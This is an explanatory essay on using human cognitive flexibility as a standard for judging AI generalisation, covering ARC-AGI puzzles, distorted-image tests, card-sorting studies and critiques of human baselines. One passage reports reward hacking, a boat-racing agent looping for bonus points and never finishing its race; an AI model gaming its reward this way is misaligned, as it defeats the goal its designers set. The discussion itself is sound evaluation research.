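# Human cognitive flexibility as a standard for judging how AI generalises

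## What is compared when AI is measured against people

In debates about artificial intelligence, human cognitive flexibility means people's ability to cope with things they have not met before. People recognise half-hidden objects, read damaged text and pick up a new rule from two or three examples. Many AI researchers treat this ability as the standard a machine should meet. Others think the comparison is misleading, or that AI should be measured without reference to people. Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of test, finding the rule in a puzzle and recognising what is shown in a degraded photograph.

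### A puzzle and a photograph

The puzzle uses grids of coloured cells. In the first demonstration, the "before" grid shows three shapes on a black background, from top to bottom a red bar, a blue square and a green cross. Only the blue square remains in the "after" grid. The rule could be to keep whatever is blue, keep squares or keep the middle shape. The second demonstration starts with four shapes, from top to bottom a blue bar, a yellow cross, a red square and a green bar, and ends with the yellow cross and the red square. None of those three rules fits this result, because the blue bar is gone, a cross remains and two shapes are kept instead of one. A rule that fits both demonstrations is to remove the top and bottom shapes. The test grid has five shapes, in colours that neither demonstration contained, and no "after" grid. The solver has to draw that grid, leaving the three inner shapes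 in place and removing the outer two.

The layout here is imaginary, but the rule comes from a puzzle that Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave to AI models and compared with human answers. The format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet (2019) introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A grid can be as small as one cell or as large as 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet wrote 1,000 of these tasks, published 800 and kept the rest for private evaluation. An answer earns credit only if it matches the correct grid exactly, and where a task has more than one test grid, *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains, the solver must get all of them right. The puzzles draw on knowledge that Chollet took to be close to innate, such as the idea of an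 object, small numbers and simple geometry, so a person needs no special training to attempt them. The series now has three editions, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) covered ordinary photographs with overlapping squares, circles and stars. A volunteer in a dark room looks at one picture for 2.5 seconds and then has two seconds to click on one of 16 icons (ball, bird, boat, dog, snake and so on). To recognise a dog behind a heap of stars, the viewer has to fill in the hidden parts, which psychologists call amodal completion and observe even in infants. The viewer doesn't have to discover a rule.

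The photograph presents a familiar task with bad input, whereas the grid puzzle's cells are all clear but the rule has to be worked out. A person or machine that does well on one may not do well on the other, and treating the two skills as one causes a good deal of confusion.

### Generalisation, and what counts as unfamiliar

Both tests concern *generalisation*, which means doing well on cases that differ from those a system learned from. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that the word can also mean the process of forming a general rule, or the rule itself. Test scores mostly measure how well a system applies what it has learned to new cases.

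Chollet adds a complication: new to whom? A program that correctly labels photographs absent from its training set generalises in the usual sense. But its developers may have known what was coming and built in some help. Chollet therefore also defines a stricter version, which counts only situations that neither the system nor its developers had encountered. (He thinks people pass the equivalent test, since people today handle situations that no human met during the evolution of the species.)

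A *distortion* is a change to an input, such as noise, blur or occlusion, that leaves the right answer unchanged. Li and colleagues' distortions change P(X), the mix of pictures X that a system is given, but not P(Y|X), the label Y that goes with a given picture. In an *abstraction test*, such as the grid puzzle, the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples, or by exploration, and apply it to a new case.

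*Out-of-distribution* means unlike the data in a system's training set, so the same picture can be out-of-distribution for one model and familiar to another. Blur and noise used to be safe choices for a test because the standard training collection, ImageNet, consisted of curated photographs without them. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a far larger collection taken from the web, and easily found pictures with much the same noise, blur and weather effects as the older tests. A model trained on such a collection may do well on blurred photographs simply because its training set contained many of them. The stars and circles were chosen because they almost never appear in that form on the web.

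Nobody can run the same check on a person. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that people have no finite, controlled training set, only a lifetime of varied experience, and that the term therefore has no clear meaning for them. Their remedy is to define it by difficulty. For each type and strength of distortion they compute

Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted pictures − mean logit accuracy on clean pictures) ÷ standard deviation of logit accuracy on clean pictures

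The logit of an accuracy *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people typically name 95% of clean pictures and 70% of blurred ones, giving logits of 2.94 and 0.85. If the standard deviation on clean pictures is 0.5, dividing the difference by it gives a Δ of about −4.2. A more negative Δ means a larger departure from normal viewing. Xu and colleagues scored 65 combinations of distortion and strength this way, then used a clustering method to sort the scores into four bands: reference, near, far and extreme, the last being the band where people do no better than guessing.

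This definition is workable, but it replaces unfamiliarity with difficulty, and familiar things can still be difficult. Thick fog, for example, is hard to see through even for someone who has often driven in it. So when someone claims that people handle out-of-distribution pictures better than machines do, "out-of-distribution" may mean "absent from the training set" for the machine and "hard to see" for the person.

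### Flexibility in the psychologist's sense

In psychology, *cognitive flexibility* usually means something narrower, the ability to drop a rule or approach that no longer works and take up another. The best-known measure is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The participant sees four cards, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The participant then receives another card, such as one showing two red circles, and has to match it to one of the four. This card matches the triangle in colour, the stars in number and the blue circles in shape. The experimenter does not explain the rule and says only whether the match is right or wrong.

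Suppose the rule is colour. Most people find it within a few cards. *Assessing the role of attentional inhibition and cognitive flexibility* (Hughes, Ball and Judge, 2026) used a version in which the rule then changes without warning after ten correct sorts. If the new rule is shape, a card with two red circles now belongs with the blue circles instead of the red triangle. The person sorting will probably get the first card after the change wrong, which in itself matters little. If they keep sorting by colour after the feedback has turned negative, psychologists call this a perseverative error, and a high count of these errors indicates low flexibility.

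The card test itself has problems as a yardstick. *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Middle Childhood* describes it as widely regarded as the gold standard, yet cites a meta-analysis in which the correlation between people's scores on two occasions generally ran from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on which score was used. Researchers also score the test in different ways. *The association of cognitive task scores with energy intake measurement error*, a nutrition study, used the percentage of correct sorts instead of perseverative errors. Hohl and Dolcos (2024), in *Measuring cognitive flexibility*, review work that treats flexibility as an ability, a property of cognitive states, a personality trait or an ingredient of creativity, and they report that laboratory tasks and questionnaires show little or no association with each other. Anyone judging a machine against "human cognitive flexibility"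 therefore has to choose first which of several quantities to use.

AI researchers usually mean something looser by "flexibility". Chollet's scale of generalisation defines "robustness" as the ability to handle new examples of a known task, and "flexibility" as the ability to handle a broad category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. His example of flexibility is a domestic robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The next level up is "extreme generalisation", the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

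None of this requires giving up an old rule. The covered photograph contains no rule change at all. The grid puzzle comes a little closer, since a good solver discards guesses such as "keep whatever is blue", but there is no established habit to break and no experimenter calling out "wrong". The card test, for its part, has just three candidate rules, where an ARC puzzle can have almost any. So a good result on ARC is weak evidence of flexibility in the psychologist's sense, and the reverse holds too. (Researchers have also put the card test itself to AI models: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) sets out a version for language models, and *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports parity with people.)

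### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists separate *performance*, what a system scores on a test, from *competence*, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the example of a student who cheats in an exam and so has performance without competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the opposite example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but lets slip "I swimmed yesterday".

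Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition can apply to a machine, so it avoids the possible objection that "knowledge" already assumes a human mind. Real conditions are seldom ideal, and for an AI model they depend heavily on the *harness*, the software around the model during a test, which determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. Changing the harness can change the same model's score, much as pen and paper can help a student who fails at mental arithmetic.

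### Four uses of the human standard

The *human baseline* is the human result with which an AI's score is compared. It depends on who took the test, under what conditions, and which statistic the researchers report. It also depends on what the baseline is for. Researchers use baselines for at least four purposes, often without distinguishing them.

People can be the *target* for AI. Ilievski and colleagues credit people with learning from few examples, combining known parts in new ways and tolerating noise, and Chollet defines the "generality" he wants from AI by the range of tasks within human experience. Using people as the target is sound if they generalise better than the alternatives in ways that matter for the machine's work. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer could vary by task. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* argues that people prefer simple ways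 to generalise even when these are not ideal, and that AI systems often generalise better than people and sometimes worse.

Xu and colleagues use people as a *measuring scale* for how hard an item is. People need not be especially good at the task for this to work, but different groups of people must find the same items hard, and equal human difficulty must make two items comparable for the purpose at hand. Each of their distorted conditions had four participants, so the first requirement deserves more testing than they gave it.

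People used as a *comparison group* serve roughly as the control group does in a medical trial, and researchers study how the AI differs from them. One common measure is *error consistency*, the degree to which two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It equals 1 when they make mistakes on exactly the same items and 0 when the overlap is no greater than chance. The comparison is sound if both sides face the same task under equivalent constraints, so that any remaining difference reflects competence. Firestone calls such comparisons "species-fair", a term borrowed from animal research. Equivalent constraints take work to arrange. Human vision, for instance, is sharp only at the centre of gaze, while an image classifier may receive every part of a picture at the same resolution but have to choose from a fixed list of labels. *On Benchmarking Human-like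 Intelligence in Machines* surveys a growing body of advice on the problem.

The least demanding use of human results is the *solvability check*, which takes human success as evidence that a task can be done. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports a laboratory study with 82,880 trials and twelve kinds of distortion. It argues from people's high accuracy that good performance on many distortions at once must be possible in principle. This inference is sound if at least one person solved each item without a lucky guess, using the same information the machine receives, so average scores hardly matter. Failure by every volunteer does not show that an item is unsolvable, because a machine may still find a solution.

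A single human score can be used for several of these purposes. Readers may treat a human score on ARC both as the level AI has to reach and as proof that the puzzles can be solved. A few gifted solvers would be enough to prove that, but they would poorly represent people in general.

### Three positions and five questions

Chollet argues that human flexibility should be the target because people are the clearest example of a system that can handle truly new situations. Millière and Rathkopf object that machines may succeed and fail in different ways from people, so that tests built around people misjudge them. A third position leaves people out of the measurement. It starts from the 2007 definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", without reference to humans. Chollet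 quotes and criticises this definition.

Five questions divide these positions, and evidence bears on all of them:

- Do people cope better than machines with distorted and incomplete input? The case for a human target in vision leans on the answer being yes.
- Do people and machines fail on the same problems? Two systems with equal accuracy may still make quite different mistakes.
- What does the human score on an abstraction test measure? It could reflect a typical adult, a motivated volunteer or the best of a group.
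- Does an equal score mean an equal grasp of the abstraction, or can a solver reach the right grid by a rule the puzzle's designer never intended?
- Do machines generalise better when their makers build them to be more like people? If they do, human flexibility is useful to engineers as well as to examiners.

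## The case for making human flexibility the target

Researchers who want AI to reach human flexibility give four main reasons. People are the only clear example of a mind that copes with a very wide range of new things. They learn from little experience. If an untrained person can solve a problem, a machine's failure on it can't be blamed on the problem. And AI has to work in places built for people, beside people who need to predict what it will do. Someone could accept some of these reasons and reject others. Some only require AI to do at least as well as people, while others require it to generalise in a similar way.

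The goal of matching human flexibility predates today's chatbots. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that machines needed causal models of the world, an intuitive understanding of physics and other minds, and the ability to build new ideas from known parts. Two years later Chollet proposed a way to measure progress.

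### The only known example

Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC tests. *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation's page on its approach, calls the human mind "our only existence proof of general intelligence". If you want a machine that can handle many kinds of unfamiliar tasks, it makes sense to judge it against the one system known to do so.

Human flexibility has limits. Chollet compares the mind to a fit body. Such a body can climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, though it evolved for none of these, but it would be useless on Venus. People can quickly find a near-shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and effectively helpless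 in four.

Chollet calls a human frame of reference "necessary" for measuring intelligence, even though the human mind is specialised. His argument begins with the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A measure of intelligence therefore needs a chosen range of tasks, and he thinks tasks relevant to people are the only range that researchers can meaningfully approach for now.

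That is a good argument for using human *tasks*, but it doesn't fully justify using human *scores*. A hospital could choose a task because patients care about it and then count errors without testing any doctors. Similarly, the existence proof shows only that a level of ability is attainable, and Chollet himself sees no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. So the argument supports using human performance as a minimum target for AI.

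The sweeping claim made by the word "only" is also harder to defend than it was in 2019. ARC Prize's page attributes open-ended discovery only to humans, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the organisation was itself pointing to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with the AI model Claude. A person took part in that work, so it isn't an example of a machine coping alone with whatever comes along.

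### Skill, and what it took to acquire it

The argument from little experience depends on distinguishing being good at something from being good at learning. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that could also have been used to learn many other things. We can't infer the same abilities from a machine that plays well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but what its engineers had learned applied to little except similar board games.

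Practice can mislead in the same way. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet imagines an extreme case, a lookup table that stores past situations and, in each new one, copies the action from the closest match. With unlimited data, it could master any video game while barely being able to generalise.

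Developers can therefore "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or with training data. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns both into skill at new tasks. For a single task, the idea is roughly

intelligence = expected value of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

To make the terms exact, he uses program length. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task well enough. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S, and H(S | X) is the length needed when X is available for free. Then:

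- *Priors* = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] ÷ H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system holds before training.
- *Experience* adds up the relevant new information at each training step, H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data), and divides the total by H(S). A repeated lesson adds nothing for a system that absorbed it the first time, but does count for one that did not.
- *Generalisation difficulty* = H(S | T, system at the start) ÷ H(S), where T is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training cases. This is the share of the solution that neither T nor the initial system supplies.

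The full measure averages over all the tasks in the chosen scope:

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ P(C) · GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the required skill, ω is the value placed on the task, and GD, P and E are the three quantities above. The sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system to the required skill, with each course weighted by its probability P(C). A system that only sometimes learns the task therefore scores lower.

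Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive part. In Chollet's example, a program is given two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the "true" point and 0.65 from the "false" one. If the shortest rule that fit the training points had also worked on the test point, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero.

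Suppose two programs learn the same unfamiliar card game (the numbers here are invented). Both start with 20% of the solution built in and end up winning 60% of their test games. The fast learner learns the missing 80% the first time it comes up. The slow learner keeps forgetting what it has learned, and by the end it has received information equal to 180% of the solution.

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
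|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.15 |

The two are equally skilled, but on this measure the fast learner is twice as intelligent. A third program, whose developer had written in the winning strategy, would also win 60% of its games but score close to zero, because it would have almost nothing left to generalise.

Nobody can calculate these figures for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet mentions using a computable approximation, and he admits that ARC does not quantify generalisation difficulty. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, also questions whether intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. In practice, the formula is useful as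 a guide to making comparisons fair by using tasks that are new to everyone, limiting the experience available and giving both sides similar starting knowledge.

### Core knowledge

For the shared starting knowledge, Chollet turned to *core knowledge*, a theory associated with the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It holds that people start life with a few assumptions about the world:

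- Objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

In one ARC puzzle, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. In another, a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle, and in a third, the solver counts shapes to find the most common one. Chollet excludes words, arrows, cats and chess, all of which people have to learn about. The newest edition, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, rules out even the convention that green means "go".

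A test in written English would put any person or machine that didn't know English at a disadvantage. Conversely, if a program had a large store of puzzle-specific knowledge, its score would mostly reflect how clever its developers were.

The control is imperfect. Chollet acknowledges that psychologists have not settled what people know at birth, and that ARC may not capture that knowledge correctly. He also writes that AI systems with more extensive priors than ARC assumes should not take the test. That condition is hard to enforce with large commercial models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes Google's Gemini 3 working on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle presented as numbers. The correct colours appeared in the model's reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or its colour code. This strongly suggests that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data.

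### How little experience do people need?

An ARC task has 3.3 demonstrations on average. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said that people can pick up the rule from one or two. He said the "algorithm" in a human head is orders of magnitude more efficient than AI's, and that people don't really have training data, apart from "a few evolutionary priors".

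Ilievski and colleagues attribute people's ability to learn from few examples to common sense that comes from evolution, experience or both, and to a lifetime of observing regularities in nature. Someone who solves a puzzle by working out "remove the top and bottom shapes" from two demonstrations has already spent years stacking, sorting and clearing away objects. In Chollet's formula, whatever part of that experience is relevant to the puzzle would count as priors.

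Efficient learning is still worth having, because data can be expensive and a robot that learns by trial and error may break things. These are reasons to want as much efficiency as possible, and they give no special importance to the human level. An AI that needed half as many examples as a person would be better still. The argument therefore supports using human efficiency as a minimum and as a convenient scale for measuring AI.

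### Defining AGI by human learning

ARC Prize uses this argument to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The organisation rejects a popular definition of AGI as a system able to automate most economically valuable work, because that describes skill, which developers can increase by adding training data.

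Human flexibility as a target also has a working test. AGI has not been achieved as long as people can find tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) says that AGI will have arrived when no such tasks remain, and Kamradt calls this an "observational definition".

The definition and the test can give different results. An AI might learn nearly everything faster than people but fail the test because of one odd weakness. Another might pass despite its weaknesses because the puzzle designers couldn't think of tasks that exposed them. The test also leaves out tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, so in practice an AI "matches" people if it does no worse than they do.

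ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* words the standard more loosely, saying that AGI arrives when a system can "learn like a human". The scoring doesn't require a system to learn in the same way as people, though the phrase could literally mean that. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that the scoring compares the number of actions an AI needs to finish each level with the number people needed, counting both exploration and execution. The final rules also limit the extra credit for beating people.

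The definition was seriously tested in 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. It called the result a major milestone but not AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

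This is consistent, since the definition covers *any* skill and ARC Prize had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. But it also shows how little one test can prove. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target". Faisal reports that the planned ARC-AGI-4 is about invention. The requirement that tasks be "easy for humans" may be harder to meet there, because few untrained people produce genuinely new ideas on demand.

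It is also unclear what "as efficiently" should measure. Astra was more efficient than people in actions but far less efficient in money. Its run at the highest reasoning setting cost $17,332 on a set of 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. In Chollet's terms, the comparison is unresolved because nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge either side brought to the games.

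### If a person can solve it

When a machine gets a puzzle wrong, its makers may say that the puzzle was ambiguous, had too few examples or had a mistaken answer key. A correct answer from an untrained person is strong evidence against all three. For the original ARC, Chollet relied on three people with high IQs who worked separately, and at least one of them solved each task. The later editions are stricter. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public independently solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, and that ARC-AGI-3 has the same minimum for each complete game.

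Random guessing can't plausibly explain these successes. A typical ARC grid has about 90 cells and ten possible colours, so there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill it in. Luck can matter more when a solver has to choose between two reasonable rules, which is one reason solvers get more than one attempt. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers tested the games with random players and set a threshold that random play should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with allowances for the easy opening levels.

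Since the information is enough for some solver, a failure can be attributed to the AI system, provided that "system" includes the harness. On the same variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University, which let the model write code to search its own history. *ARC-AGI-3* reasonably concludes that the model could perceive the game well enough but lacked a strategy that the harness supplied.

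People solve an item using what they already know as well as the information on the screen. If a game implicitly depended on knowing how keys and doors work, human success would show only that it was solvable for someone with a human upbringing. A machine's failure might then come from missing knowledge instead of poor generalisation. The solvability argument therefore depends on how well the items are restricted to core knowledge.

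At best, the argument supports only checking that the tasks can be solved. The solver needn't be human, since another program working from the same information would prove this equally well. The argument is not a reason for AI to match the typical human score.

### Working among people

Kitchens, road junctions and tax forms all rely on what people notice and infer without being told. A robot in a kitchen has to recognise an unlabelled cupboard it has never seen. Chollet expects a program that solved ARC with human-like priors to have an advantage in such settings. He suggests it would readily understand human demonstrations and behave as people expect, but he calls his claims about such a program "highly speculative".

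For the kitchen itself, doing no worse than people is enough. Working *with* people is more demanding, and Ilievski and colleagues focus mainly on this. They describe people and machines as good at generalising in different ways. Besides the strengths mentioned earlier, such as learning from few examples, people cope well with unfamiliar data and often reason about causes. Statistical learners, such as neural networks, handle very large and complex datasets well. They make fast and accurate inferences when new cases resemble the training data, and they can approximate almost any mathematical function.

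The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. In their table, statistical methods get no mark for learning from few examples, but the table has no partial marks, and in the same article they call the few-shot abilities of large language models "remarkable". Other kinds of program also have some of the supposedly human strengths. Symbolic systems, which work with explicit rules, are good at combining known parts, and systems that compare each new case with stored ones can learn from few examples and cope with shifts in the data.

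Suppose an AI diagnoses one type of tumour and a doctor diagnoses another. If the AI's categories are unrelated to the doctor's concepts, the doctor has no good way to find out which of them is wrong. Ilievski and colleagues think it is usually enough for an AI's outputs to fit human concepts, whatever process produced them. But when a person and an AI disagree, they need shared concepts and relations to trace the error. This matters in practice because in many domains human-AI teams still perform worse than the better partner would alone.

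When AI works with people, there is a reason for it to match them in some respects, beyond doing no worse than they do. An AI that generalised better than any doctor, but in ways no doctor could anticipate, would be hard to work with. But it shouldn't match people in everything. People overgeneralise too, for instance when they stereotype, and an AI that misread exactly the same scans as the doctor would be useless as a second opinion. The argument supports human *concepts* as a target, and using people as a comparison group to find out where an AI's generalisations differ from what the people working with it expect.

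## The case that tests built around people misjudge machines

Some researchers agree that people generalise well in many situations, but doubt that comparisons with people reveal much about machines. They think a comparison is informative only if researchers describe human abilities accurately, test people and machines under equivalent conditions and accept that a machine may have an ability in a non-human form, and they think few studies do all of this. Their objection concerns how machines are tested and leaves open what AI should aim for. Millière and Rathkopf state that they are discussing only how to assess language models fairly, not whether the models should have human-like abilities.

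### An inflated picture of people

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) warns against "anthropofabulation", which means defining a mental ability by the form it takes in people and then overestimating how well people do it. A machine can then fail a standard that people don't meet either.

Research on animals offers a precedent. In some experiments that compared children with chimpanzees, the child sat on a familiar caregiver's lap, while the chimpanzee faced a stranger through Plexiglas. Anyone who assumed that human thinking doesn't need such support had little reason to notice the difference.

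Buckner finds similar mistakes in common complaints about deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the links between many layers of simple units. One is that they need too much data. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, learned from 160,000 recorded human games and then played more than 100 million against itself. Its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. Human vision takes in roughly ten images a second, so an infant who spends ten minutes with a new toy gets about 6,000 views of it, which common sense counts as one example. The brain also replays memories during sleep, and Buckner thinks a fair count would run to tens of thousands.

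That count is too high as a measure of experience, because most of those views barely differ from the one before, and Chollet's formula counts only new information. Buckner's reply shows that "one example" is the wrong figure for the infant, but not that people and networks need similar amounts of data.

Critics also complain that machines exploit loopholes. A program that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses and never finishing the race. Critics took this as a sign that such programs don't understand their task. Buckner points to a similar loophole in *Fallout 4*, where players built and dismantled statues of a baseball player for twelve hours straight because each statue earned them a few points. We blame the game's designers for this rather than conclude that the players misunderstood the game. But we have other evidence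 about the players, who could presumably explain the trick and also play the game as intended. The boat program provided no such evidence, so treating the two cases differently isn't entirely bias.

Buckner's argument mostly concerns how we picture human learning. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) review experiments in which human generalisation fails. In one of them, people and rats learned to sort items that varied along two dimensions. Suppose the items are shapes that differ in size and brightness. In the easy version, every shape above a certain size belongs to one category. In the hard version, the category depends on size and brightness together, and no simple rule about either is enough. With enough training, both species learned both versions equally well. When tested on new items, the rats did about as well on the hard version as on the easy one, but people's accuracy dropped substantially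 on the hard version. In a similar study, about a third of the participants relied on a simple rule that clearly didn't fit.

People show the same preference elsewhere, for example when they approximate a curve with a straight line. After large gains on one memory task, they do no better on very similar tasks that they haven't practised. They also find it hard to stop attending to a feature that used to matter, which psychologists would call a failure of cognitive flexibility. Thalmann and Schulz contrast this with AI systems, whose training can assign an error directly to the relevant features.

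Thalmann and Schulz don't conclude that people generalise badly. Seven-month-old infants can recognise a pattern such as ABA in syllables they have never heard, and adults usually do well at once when a task has a simple rule about an obvious feature. A human score therefore depends heavily on the kind of rule the test designer chose. ARC includes only puzzles that people have solved, which is a reasonable way to check that they are solvable. But this favours the kinds of rule that people find, so we can't use the scores to compare people and machines on other kinds. Thalmann and Schulz still call ARC a first step towards fair measurement. They want tests to define the ability clearly, draw on several domains and use tasks that are new to everyone who takes them.

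### Obstacles that hide an ability

Overestimating people is one way to judge a machine unfairly, and Millière and Rathkopf describe two others. The first, which they call *auxiliary oversight*, is overlooking the possibility that a machine failed a test for some reason other than lacking the ability being tested.

Suppose you want to know whether a language model can tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. You could show it both sentences and ask which is better, or you could compare the probabilities it assigns to them, since language models work by assigning probabilities to text. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tried both methods in 2024, and comparing probabilities often gave better results. Asking the model for a verdict adds a second task, because it must also answer a question about grammar. A small child can likewise speak grammatically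 without being able to answer such questions.

A model can also fail a test because of how it receives its input. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single chunk rather than three separate digits. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz) describes how this can cause errors in sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999. Grouping the digits from the right, as people do with commas, can greatly improve the answers. The sum is the same, so the earlier errors can't simply mean that the model can't add.

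A model may also need more computation. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated steps before it answers. In the test sentence, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and has to get larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. After a few steps it favoured "jars", but with more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

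In other cases the obstacle is inside the model. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2). They examined the networks' internal workings and found that a network could already contain a general method for adding while memorised answers still interfered with it. This interference lowered test scores until further training removed the memorised answers.

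This kind of argument could excuse almost any failure, since there is always something else to blame. Millière and Rathkopf therefore set two conditions for what counts as an extra task demand. It must lower performance, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability the test is meant to measure. On a test of grammar, having to give verdicts on sentences meets both conditions. A puzzle's abstractness would not excuse failure on a test of abstraction, because dealing with abstraction is what the test measures.

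Whether a hidden ability matters depends on why someone is testing. A company that wants to use a model as it stands needs to know how often the model answers correctly, and an ability that never shows in the answers doesn't help. But someone predicting what the model could do with a better prompt or more computing time needs to know about hidden abilities.

### When a different method counts against a machine

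The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that a machine has no general solution if it reaches its answers differently from people, even when it does as well as they do or better. For example, a model might learn a general procedure for addition that no person uses. It could add numbers it has never seen, perhaps more accurately than we can. We could deny that it can really add only by defining addition as "adding the way people do".

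Millière and Rathkopf see a similar problem in arguments about grammar. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that language models have no genuine knowledge of syntax because they are statistical systems trained to predict the next word. Millière and Rathkopf point to growing evidence from inside the models that these systems do represent the nested structure of sentences, though perhaps not in the way linguistic theory proposes. If knowing syntax requires the particular machinery that linguists attribute to people, then language models lack that knowledge by definition, and testing them for it is pointless.

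Still, some methods are worse than others. In an earlier version of their article, Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a giant table of memorised sums, which, like Chollet's lookup table for video games, would hardly generalise. They suggest judging a method by how general and flexible it is, regardless of whether it resembles the human method.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, trained a network to detect whether a picture contained a closed shape. Each picture had one main outline of three to nine straight lines, either closed or open, with some loose lines scattered around it. The network was right 99.95% of the time and people 88.39%. From these scores, the network seems to understand what "closed" means better than people do.

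The researchers then changed the pictures without retraining the network. It did well on most curved outlines and on outlines with more sides. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the colour of the lines, and with some changes of thickness. People who saw white lines instead of black ones scored 90.52%.

A second network could see only patches 33 pixels square, so it couldn't follow an outline all the way round, but it still got close to 90%. The loose lines in the training pictures were all fairly long, so a short line with a free end was a strong clue that the main outline was open. The first network probably didn't depend much on this clue, because it still did well on pictures with shorter loose lines. The shortcut that Funke and colleagues found may therefore not explain the first network's 99.95%.

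The network's failure counts against it because a method is worse if it breaks under small changes, and we can say so without knowing how people do the task. The colour of the line doesn't affect whether an outline is closed. By the same standard, the people in the sorting experiment had a worse method than the rats, because theirs worked in training but failed on new items.

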